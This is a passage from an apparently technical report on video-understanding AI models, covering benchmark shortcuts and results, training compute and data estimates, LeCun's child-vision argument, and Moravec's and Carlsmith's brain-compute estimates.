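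The problem has become more common. Models could break about 19 per cent of the benchmarks released up to 2024 without any visual input, compared with 34 per cent of those released in 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is that developers use language models to write questions, which can leave patterns in the wording.

A model may also have been trained on the test questions. *TempCore* (2025) tested two related models without showing them any video frames. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has extra training on pictures and video, scored 8.7 points higher on Video-MME and 13.3 points higher on LongVideoBench than the text-only Qwen3-8B. The extra training may have included benchmark questions, or it may have made the model better at multiple choice. *TempCore* could not determine which. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by filming new footage.

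### The main offline and streaming benchmarks

Video-MME, released in 2024, became the usual general test of video models. The paper that introduced it, *Video-MME*, describes videos lasting from 11 seconds to an hour and covering six broad subjects, with questions and answers written by people. According to Epoch AI's *Video-MME*, the results come in three video-length bands, each with and without subtitles. A supplier who quotes one figure should say which length band it covers and whether the model had subtitles.

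LVBench, MINERVA and Video-MMMU also use recordings. Video-MMMU tests whether a model can learn from professional videos in several disciplines. StreamingBench and OVO-Bench test models on live questions.

| Benchmark | Recent result | Model and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 90.4% | Qwen3.8-Max, with subtitles |
| LVBench | 88.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, searching the recording |
| MINERVA | 79.0% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, searching the recording |
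| StreamingBench | 81.3% | Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) with HERMES |
| OVO-Bench | 67.7% | Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters), last four frames |

The first result is Alibaba's own figure, reposted by Tabbit. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85 per cent on Video-MME in 2025, according to Baddepudi and colleagues. The other results come from tests described in "Choosing a way to reduce the processing".

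Both streaming results in the table come from a small open model, while the offline results come from much stronger commercial ones, so the table doesn't show that streaming questions are harder than offline ones. The LVBench and MINERVA results also depend on having a finished recording to search.

### Video-MME-v2 and its linked questions

By 2026 the strongest models scored so highly on Video-MME that the test could hardly separate them. Its developers also saw a clear gap between those scores and users' experience, according to the project page for its successor, *Video-MME v2*. A model could earn points for scattered correct answers without following the whole video. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) introduced a harder test in April.

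The new test has 800 videos with four linked questions each. Every question has eight options, so guessing scores 12.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the videos date from 2025 or later, which makes it less likely that models saw them in training. The team also gave Gemini 3 Pro the questions without the videos, and removed those it could answer from the text alone.

The questions for each video form one of two kinds of group. One kind, the consistency group, tests one ability in several ways. In a counting group, for example, the model counts the players in one frame, the kinds of action in a short clip, the repetitions of one action across several clips, and the segments in the whole video. A model that gets *N* of the four right scores (*N* ÷ 4)² for the group, so two correct answers earn 25 points out of 100, three earn 56 and four earn 100.

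The questions in a coherence group follow a chain of reasoning. If a character fakes his death, the model must identify the apparent signs of his death, notice what doesn't fit, work out why he would pretend, and reach the right conclusion. Only the correct answers before the first mistake count. A model that answers the first, second and fourth questions correctly gets credit for only the first two.

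| | Linked-question score | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, with sound | 90.7 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with sound | 49.4 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, frames only | 38.2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with subtitles | 39.1 | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, frames only | 30.3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, with subtitles | 37.0 | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, frames only | 26.4 | 44.7% |

The best model trailed the human experts by 29 points on individual questions and by 41 points on the linked-question score. The team concludes that even the best models often fail to answer related questions consistently. However, much of the difference between the two gaps comes from the squaring used to calculate the linked-question score.

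If a model has the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly, and its answers are independent, its average score in a consistency group is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 4. For Gemini, whose overall accuracy was 66.1 per cent, the formula gives 49.3, and its actual score in these groups was 50.8. For GPT-5 the two figures are 37.1 and 37.4, and for the human experts they are 91.3 and 91.7. If accuracy in the consistency groups matches overall accuracy, both the models and the human experts were about as consistent as their accuracy would predict.

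In the coherence groups, Gemini scored 47.0, while equally accurate answers that were independent of one another would score about 30. The early questions are easier, which explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that when Gemini followed the start of a chain, it usually kept following it.

The human score is probably a little high because it comes from the team's 50 reviewers, who had also checked the questions and answers for mistakes. Gemini's score may be a little low because the team used that model to find weak questions and revise them. GPT-5 received 50 frames per video, about one every 12 seconds, so missing frames may have caused some of its errors. These factors are unlikely to explain a 29-point gap in ordinary accuracy.

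Sound and subtitles mattered a great deal. Without sound, Gemini's accuracy fell by 9.3 points. Reasoning at length before answering raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without, but lowered KimiVL-16B's by 3.3 points either way. Extra reasoning can't supply an event that the model missed, and it may lead the model to reject an event that it saw.

Gemini's two lowest scores, both below 30, were for actions and movement and for the physical world. A kitchen assistant would need these abilities most, so the results by type are more useful than the overall ranking for someone choosing a model.

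The 41-point gap applies to models from early 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, and the April results don't show how much of the gap they have closed.

### Newer models on questions without shortcuts

For a later test, Song and colleagues started with about 500,000 questions from existing benchmarks. They removed those that small models could answer using shortcuts, ranked the rest by how well they resisted attack, and kept 840 of the hardest. Some models received a fixed set of frames, while others worked as agents that could choose frames, crop them and zoom in.

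| | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, agent | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, agent | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, agent | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
| Human volunteers | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model tested | 19.0% | 4.8% |

GPT-6 Astra gained 60.6 points from the video, so language cues can explain only a small part of its score. One question uses a video of a butterfly emerging from its cocoon, played backwards. All nine open models, and Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames, chose the ordinary order of events. The three strongest agents identified that the video was reversed. Relying on the usual order would have given the wrong answer, so these agents must have used the video.

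GPT-6 Astra's lead over people doesn't mean that it is generally better than they are at understanding video. The volunteers scored 56, 68, 56 and 40 per cent in the four subject groups. These scores are consistent with as few as 25 questions per group, which would give their overall score a margin of error of about ten points. The volunteers also faced unusually hard questions, whereas the experts in *Video-MME-v2* had studied the questions closely. A human score depends on who answered, how long they had and whether they could rewind.

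The open models' scores may be too low, because the selection removed many questions that similar models could answer. The benefit of tools is also hard to judge from the table. Claude Opus 5's two scores differ by 13.8 points, but Song and colleagues report a gain of 19.8 points on matched questions, so the two rows probably don't cover the same questions.

Some questions were still too hard for every system. In one video, a person wearing a camera walks through a furniture shop for about five minutes. The question is how many price tags the person touches after closing a drawer. The right answer is four, but all three of the strongest agents answered one. A model would need the same ability to tell a cook how many spoonfuls of sugar went in after the flour.

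*VideoGAIA* (2026) combines watching with research. Models could go back over a video and search the web, but none of those tested reached 60 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.0 per cent, while the later Opus 4.8 scored 36.9, so a buyer should repeat the kitchen test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Police body-camera footage

Benchmark results don't show how well a model will do on footage from a particular workplace. Police forces increasingly use AI to help analyse body camera recordings. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (September 2026) reported that in one out of four cases, models couldn't identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

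Both are plain events that can decide the outcome of a complaint or a trial. A body camera moves with the officer and may point away from the officer's hands, so its footage may be harder for a model to understand than the edited videos in many benchmarks. A model that scores 90 per cent on Video-MME could therefore do much worse on a patrol recording.

The overall error rate doesn't show whether the models overlooked real events or reported ones that hadn't happened. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recordings show a drawn gun, and a model misses a quarter of those and wrongly flags a quarter of the rest. It finds 30 of the 40 but also flags 240 recordings without a drawn gun, so only one in nine of its alerts is correct. A police force could have someone check every flagged recording to weed out the false alarms, but it would still miss the ten cases the model didn't flag. A buyer therefore needs to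 know both error rates, as with the alerts in "Making a model respond at the right moment".

### How much a high score proves

The evidence suggests that models' high scores come partly from understanding video and partly from language cues and luck in which frames or questions came up, in proportions that depend on the test.

Language cues clearly inflate many scores, as shown by the ExAct result and the 35 benchmarks that models could exploit without seeing a frame. Frame order also matters less than one would expect in a test of video understanding. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran the full set of order tests, models typically kept 96 per cent of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. They kept more than 90 per cent even on six of 15 benchmarks that their developers say test reasoning about time. These percentages can understate the loss, though. On a two-option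 test, a model that falls from 60 to 57.6 per cent keeps 96 per cent of its accuracy but loses almost a quarter of its margin over guessing.

The questions in the shuffling tests may not require order, so the results don't show that models can't use it. *Watch, Don't Glance* found losses of about ten points for two models, and *TimeBlind* (2026) reports an even stronger effect from the design of its questions. On the benchmark's strictest measure, GPT-5 scored 3.0 per cent with shuffled frames, 4.5 per cent with one frame and 1.5 per cent with none. Its ordinary accuracy was close to guessing in all three cases. A high score on a test like this is much better evidence of understanding than the same score on Video-MME.

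Luck in which frames are sampled can raise or lower a model's score. When Song and colleagues moved the sampled frames by half an interval, 9.8 per cent of the failures they rechecked became correct answers. On 18 of 30 benchmarks with videos averaging at least five minutes, the model scored clearly higher when it got more frames. A low score can therefore underrate a model that never received the frames containing the evidence. The order of the options also affects multiple-choice answers. When the researchers changed it, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL typically changed its answer to 37 per cent of the questions, though its overall accuracy usually varied by only about five points.

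Over hundreds of questions, much of this luck averages out, so it can't explain GPT-6 Astra's result. The best current models do extract a lot of information from video when they can search it and have enough time. But the cook asks about the salt only once, so it matters whether the camera caught the pinch and whether the model would give the same answer if the cook phrased the question differently. A tester can measure this reliability by asking each question in several ways, shifting the sampling slightly each time, and counting how often all the answers are right.

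## Estimating the data and computing needed for training

A developer trains a model once, before any customer uses it, while the processing calculated in earlier sections is repeated for every second of video. Buyers rarely pay for training directly, but its cost determines who can build a video model, how often a supplier can replace one, and whether adapting one to a particular kitchen is realistic.

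### The training formula

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training takes about 4 more, to work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and adds a second term for a vision encoder, based on the encoder's own parameter and token counts.

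The table applies the rule to one million hours of video at Gemini's low-resolution rate with sound and at the rate of NVIDIA's camera system, both from earlier sections. The times assume a single H100 training at 40 per cent of its peak BF16 speed, which is about 990 trillion FLOP per second.

| | 98 tokens per second | 784 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.35 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
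| 8 billion active parameters | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, 1.4 years | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 years |
| 100 billion active parameters | 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 17 years | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 136 years |

A thousand H100s would finish the smallest of these runs in 12 hours and the largest in 50 days. So "trained on a million hours of video" is a poor guide to the computing used unless the developer also gives the token rate and the number of active parameters.

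For the same model and token rate, training on an hour of video takes three times as much arithmetic as processing it once. Training on a million hours therefore takes as much as processing three million hours. A service that processed video day and night from one camera in each of 1,000 kitchens would do that much arithmetic in 125 days. With 100,000 kitchens, it would take 30 hours. Running a popular service therefore soon uses more computing than this part of training. The training total also includes text training, failed experiments and later corrections.

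The rule leaves out attention, so it is accurate only for short clips. If the 8-billion-parameter model trained on hour-long sequences at 98 tokens per second, each token would attend to about 176,000 earlier ones on average, and the total computing would be 7.5 times the rule's estimate. Adapting a trained model takes much less computing. Training the same model on 1,000 hours of kitchen clips at the higher token rate would take one H100 about four days.

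### Three ways to train on video

Many developers add vision to a finished language model, as DeepMind did with Flamingo. Others train a single model on text and pictures from the start. Shukor and colleagues compared the two approaches, using a language model with a billion parameters that had already been trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up with the one built on that language model on picture captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of text and pictures, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures.

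By the formula, training a model of this size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, half of what the earlier text training took. Starting from scratch can therefore save computing for a laboratory that would have to do all the training itself. A developer who can download a finished language model for free avoids the text training anyway.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that learns from video without any text, by predicting hidden parts of video clips. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the lists for the hidden parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder receives the whole clip and supplies the correct lists.

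The model predicts lists of numbers that represent the video, so it never has to produce pixels. Yann LeCun, one of its developers, explains why in a conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). A language model can give every possible next word a probability because the vocabulary is finite, but no one knows how to do this for every possible next frame. For example, when milk boils over, an observer can predict that it will run down the side of the pan, but not where each bubble will burst. The lists of numbers can leave out unpredictable details like these.

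Assran and colleagues used over a million hours of video and an encoder with up to a billion parameters. Their combined changes to an earlier design raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4.0 points, to 88.2 per cent. Using eleven times as many training samples added 1.0 point, and using a model three times as large added 1.5. In a separate comparison, selecting suitable scenes from a large YouTube collection raised accuracy by 1.4 points compared with using the unfiltered collection. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by selecting video carefully than by collecting more.

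Training on 16-second clips at full resolution throughout would have taken about 60 years on one GPU. Using short, low-resolution clips for most of the run, and longer, full-resolution ones only at the end, cut the time about eightfold. *LeVJEPA* (2026) reports comparable accuracy with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computing than V-JEPA 2. That comparison used still images, so the saving may not hold for recognising movement.

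In one test, V-JEPA 2 had to predict a person's next action in a kitchen from head-camera footage that stopped one second before the action began. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system. V-JEPA 2 can't answer questions by itself, so the researchers had to connect it to a language model. This kind of training can therefore replace the usual vision encoder, but a system that answers questions still needs training on text.

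### Dividing a budget between model size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs, help to find the best balance. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on text and pictures, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters, and fitted this formula:

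**prediction error = E + A ÷ N^0.301 + B ÷ D^0.335**

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain however large both became, and *A* and *B* are constants. Doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by 19 per cent, and doubling the data shrinks the third by 21 per cent. Because these effects are similar, extra computing should go about equally into more parameters and more data. The formula predicted the error of a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, to within about 0.6 per cent on average.

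In the same experiments, models with a separate vision encoder performed about as well as models without one. After further training on questions about pictures, versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.8 on average with an encoder and 47.6 without. The encoder-free models trained faster and used less memory.

Three papers extended this work. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and New York University, describes models trained to both write text and generate pictures, with video included at one frame per second. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares different shares of pictures in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 experiments with text, pictures and sound. The table shows, for each set of results, how many times more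 training tokens to use when the computing budget grows tenfold.

| Study | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, all parameters active | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tong and colleagues, all parameters active | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Tong and colleagues, with experts | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, with experts | 2.2 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, with experts | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Tong and colleagues calculate that when a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, its need for visual data grows 14 times as much as its need for text. At a trillion parameters, the factor is 51. For models with experts, their exponents give factors of only about 5 and 10. In Khandelwal and colleagues' results, the two needs grow together.

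Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. Tong and colleagues judged vision by how well the model generates pictures, while Shukor and colleagues' models produce only text. The developer of a kitchen assistant that needs to describe pictures but not draw them would do better to fit a scaling law to their own small training runs than to borrow the factor of 51. Khandelwal and colleagues say they have not yet studied long video.

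Adding pictures to the training data makes a model learn text somewhat less efficiently. Wu and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 10 per cent as many picture tokens as text tokens needs 4.7 per cent more computing to match a text-only model's error on text, and one with 30 per cent needs 16.9 per cent more. Adding video without captions may affect text less. Tong and colleagues trained a model on 520 billion text tokens and about as many video tokens. It predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a model trained on the text alone, but did slightly worse on a less familiar set of texts.

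### How much video exists and how much is usable

Repeating training data soon stops helping. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over image data was worth 63 per cent of the same amount of new data, a third pass 23 per cent and a fifth 3 per cent. If this holds for video, five passes over a million hours would take as much computing as one pass over five million hours, but would improve the model only about as much as one pass over two million.

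Metavert's *YouTube vs Common Crawl* puts uploads to YouTube at more than 500 hours of video per minute, or about 263 million hours a year. Much of it is of little use for training. Researchers led by Ethan Zuckerman at the University of Massachusetts Amherst sampled the site by generating random video addresses and checking which ones existed, according to TechSpot. *How big is YouTube?* reports that about 4 per cent of the videos they found had 10,000 views or more.

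If popular videos are of average length, that 4 per cent would amount to about 10 million hours a year. Views are a crude filter, since a popular upload may be a song over a still picture, and a video nobody watched could be ideal for training. A second estimate comes from NVIDIA, which kept about 100 million clips from 20 million hours of video for its Cosmos video generator. *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset* assumes that the clips average 30 seconds, which gives a total of 830,000 hours, again about 4 per cent. The agreement is a coincidence, but both figures suggest planning to keep a few per cent of the raw total. Neither accounts for whether a developer has permission to use the video.

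The measured size of a video collection depends on the unit. The next table gives the size of one million hours of video in several units and compares the token counts with the roughly 10 trillion tokens of text that LeCun gives for large language models.

| Measure | One million hours | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 114 years without a break | – |
| Uncompressed video, 1080p at 30 frames per second | 670 petabytes | – |
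| Compressed video at 4 megabits per second | 1.8 petabytes | – |
| Tokens as counted for Cosmos | 437 trillion | 44 times as much |
| Tokens at 784 per second | 2.8 trillion | 28% |
| Tokens at 98 per second | 0.35 trillion | 3.5% |
| Tokens of transcribed speech, 150 words per minute | 0.013 trillion | 0.1% |

(A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) The Cosmos count is so high because each token covers only 8×8 pixels over eight frames, and the video is processed at the camera's full frame rate. Depending on how tokens are counted, the same collection can therefore seem much larger than all the text a model reads or like a small addition to it. Hours are the safest unit for comparing collections, while tokens are the right unit for calculating the computing needed for training, as long as they are counted the way the model being trained divides video.

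### LeCun's argument about what a child sees

LeCun uses bytes to argue that text alone can't teach a machine how the world works. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years and now runs AMI, a company that builds models trained on video, so he has a stake in the answer. His 2024 version appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out the arithmetic line by line:

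1. A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read them.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.
3. The optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second, from a million fibres per eye at ten bytes per second each.
4. The child's eyes have therefore delivered about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text.
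5. The 10 trillion tokens are nearly all the good text that is publicly available, so more text can't close the gap.
6. Children learn most of what they know in their first years by observing and acting, and animals learn without any language. A machine that is to understand the physical world needs similar data.

These numbers are uncertain. Google's figure of four characters per token puts the text at 4 × 10¹³ bytes, which lowers the ratio to about 29. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of about 2 million bytes per second for the optic nerves, a tenth of LeCun's figure. With both changes, the child's visual input is about three times the size of the text. In a 2026 talk, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun put both at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which lowers his own ratio to about one.

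Measured in hours or tokens instead, the child takes in less data than the models. V-JEPA 2's training video is more than 60 times as long as the child's 16,000 waking hours. At Gemini's low-resolution rate, those waking hours would be 5.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number in the training text.

Most of what a child sees is the same few rooms, so the bytes contain far less information than their number suggests. According to Le, LeCun replies that self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts one part of its data from another, needs redundancy. V-JEPA 2, for example, can predict a hidden part of a clip only because the visible parts contain clues to it. This explains why repetitive video can teach a model something, but the byte count is still a poor measure of information, since a camera pointed at an empty worktop for a year would also produce an enormous number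 of bytes.

People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak, reason and cook, so sight can't be necessary for general understanding. A defender of the argument can answer that blind children still touch, hear and move, so they too learn from the world and not just from text. That is a good answer, but the argument then depends on the kind of experience a child has, and no longer on the capacity of the optic nerve.

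Language models have kept improving since 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which takes text and still images, outscored human volunteers on the difficult video questions described in "Testing whether a model understands what it watches". Because it isn't a text-only model, its success doesn't show that text alone is enough. According to The Next Web, LeCun counters that passing exams is the wrong measure, because no machine can do what a ten-year-old or a house cat does in the physical world. Wu and colleagues' results give him modest support, since training on pictures improved their models' spatial reasoning even on questions posed entirely in text.

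Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, came closer to testing the argument itself. They trained a small V-JEPA model on recordings from an 868-hour collection, filmed by head cameras worn by infants and young children. They showed the model pairs of videos that differed only in whether something physically impossible happened. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible event.

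Early in training, the model passed on 66 of 150 pairs, where guessing would give 75. Measuring the error only where and when the impossible event happened raised this to 71, and further training brought modest gains. On questions about whether moving objects keep their direction, all four models in the study scored below half, including two trained on millions of internet videos.

These results are evidence against the idea that watching is enough for today's learning methods. They don't refute LeCun, because 868 hours is only about 5 per cent of a four-year-old's waking life, and the model couldn't pick up or drop objects. If a child learns more from 16,000 hours than a model does from a million, that would suggest that the method of learning matters more than the amount of data. "Checking the estimates against animal vision" covers how much processing the brain devotes to vision.

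### Whether generating video teaches understanding

LeCun also argues that a model trained to predict pixels produces a blurry average of everything that might happen next. Current generators, including Google's Gemini Omni, avoid the blur by producing one plausible continuation. To continue a video of a tipping glass convincingly, a generator has to represent in some form that the glass will fall and the water will spill.

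Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, looked for such knowledge in Veo 3, Google's earlier generator. They report that it could outline objects, detect edges, simulate tool use and solve some mazes, although Google hadn't explicitly trained it for these tasks. They conclude that video models are on the way to becoming general vision models, much as language models became general tools for text. All the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which develops Veo. A model that can solve a maze may still fail often, and a kitchen assistant would need to be right nearly every time.

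*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for that question and describes a study in which video generators outlined organs in medical scans and predicted later scans. Judging by its title, *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) claims that these models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

Tong and colleagues' models learned to generate frames from ordinary video, and this general training accounted for most of their ability to predict what a camera would see after a given movement. They needed comparatively little footage labelled with movements. But pictures paired with text were essential for teaching the models to answer questions about pictures. Khandelwal and colleagues found that adding text to the training data helped their models understand pictures but made them worse at generating them.

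Robots provide a harder test, because a plausible but wrong prediction makes the arm miss. Assran and colleagues adapted both V-JEPA 2 and the Cosmos generator to plan a robot arm's movements, and ran ten trials per task. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and Cosmos in none, although Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video. When the task was only to grasp a box, both succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement, whereas V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many options. The V-JEPA 2 team adapted both models and ran the comparison, so a better-tuned generator might do better, but four minutes per movement would still be too slow for tasks such as cooking.

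## Checking the estimates against animal vision

LeCun compares what a child sees with the data used to train a model. Other researchers have compared the processing in eyes and brains with the processing a computer needs. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so real-time understanding of a scene is physically possible within those limits. Forecasters also wanted to know how much computing would match a brain, so that they could estimate when affordable computers would provide it.

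### Moravec's retina argument

Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it fairly well, and Moravec, who worked on robots, knew what similar operations took on a computer. The argument has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
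2. A robot vision program takes about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes 1 million × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to appear in the 2020s. (An instruction is only roughly comparable with a FLOP, but the other uncertainties are much larger.)

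The number of fibres is the most certain figure, but it is less clear what they carry. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists other things the retina does, such as anticipating movement, adapting to changes in light and signalling that an expected flash didn't come.

The 100 instructions came from working programs, but they cover only edges and movement. Carlsmith also looked at neural networks that predict the signals of individual retinal cells. Scaling these up to the whole retina gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. This scaling is uncertain because one network needs about 20 billion FLOP/s whether it predicts ten cells or 2,500, so the estimate for the retina changes about 200-fold depending on how many cells that computation is divided among. The networks may also be far larger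 than necessary. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second.

People can't tell separate images apart above roughly 10 per second, but they notice flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 instead of 10 would raise the result fivefold, a small change compared with the others.

The last step depends on what "as large" means. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, while Carlsmith cites an estimate of 0.4 cubic centimetres. At that volume, the brain would be less than 4,000 times as large as the retina. Volume may also be the wrong measure, so the table shows Carlsmith's alternatives and the whole-brain FLOP/s each gives.

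| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's retina figure | From the network models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses (connections between neurons) | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

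The results span a factor of 100 million. They also all assume that the rest of the brain works like the retina, although the retina probably changes less with experience and has fewer feedback connections.

Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but no one had independently measured that fraction. If it were one in 3,000, the same reasoning would put the estimate for the brain at about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

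The hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In 2020, a V100 GPU performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and an H100 now performs about ten times as many FLOP/s at BF16. However, a robot with a V100 would still have needed suitable software to cook dinner.

### Carlsmith's range for the whole brain

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks.

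One way to estimate the brain's computing is to model its parts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computing needed to work out when each of the 100 billion neurons fires falls in the same range.

Besides using the retina, Carlsmith scaled up from one function of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. His middle case assumes that sorting photographs uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, and that a program as good as a person at this task would need 100 times as much computing as the program mentioned above. These assumptions, which he describes as very made-up, give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

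Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Several experts thought that matching the brain would take far less computing power, though the energy limit doesn't strictly prove this.

**Communication.** The amount of data that moves around the brain could also indicate its capacity, but Carlsmith didn't check estimates of this kind.

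Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. At FP8 and 40 per cent utilisation, the plausible range is equivalent to about an eightieth of an H100 up to about 126 H100s.

The true figure could lie outside that range. One research group needed a network using about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, which would imply 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. But counting parts can greatly overstate how much a machine computes. Carlsmith applied the method to a V100 as if nobody knew how the chip worked. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip can do.

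### A brain and a model watching the same kitchen

The model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to process 30 frames per second, 50% more than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the first depends on the assumptions made about the model. A model with 37 billion active parameters would need about 0.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and attention to earlier frames would increase the requirement for either model.

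The comparison makes it hard to argue that live vision must need far more arithmetic than a few GPUs can supply. It is much weaker evidence about efficiency, because Carlsmith's figure covers everything a brain does, including hearing, moving and learning. He guesses that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If vision needs the same share of the brain's computing, the model uses 15 to 150 times as much as the brain's visual system would require. Estimating vision's share from energy use instead would probably make it larger, because the cerebellum, which is important for movement, has about 80 per cent of the neurons but uses less than 10 per cent of the energy.

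Matching the amount of arithmetic in animal vision does not guarantee matching its ability, because ability also depends on training. In *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild*, training greatly improved Qwen3-VL's responses without adding any parameters. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out memory and memory speed.

Brains and video models also allocate computation differently. A standard video model fully processes every token, even when the token shows the same patch of worktop as a second ago. Much of the optic nerve's signal encodes differences in light between neighbouring places or successive moments, rather than complete frames, and the brain uses predictions to fill gaps. Carlsmith's range depends on this selective processing, because he counts computation at a synapse only when a signal arrives. Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at least 1,000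 times his count for the same simple calculation.

Narrow tasks may need very little computing. A fruit fly steers by sight in flight with fewer than 200,000 neurons. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Carlsmith's range for firing, that comes to less than 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The 8-billion-parameter model needs more than 60 times as much to follow one kitchen camera. The fly's example suggests that a robot arm could use a small, fast system to avoid a hand and leave questions about the recipe to a larger one.

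### A billion bits in, about ten bits out

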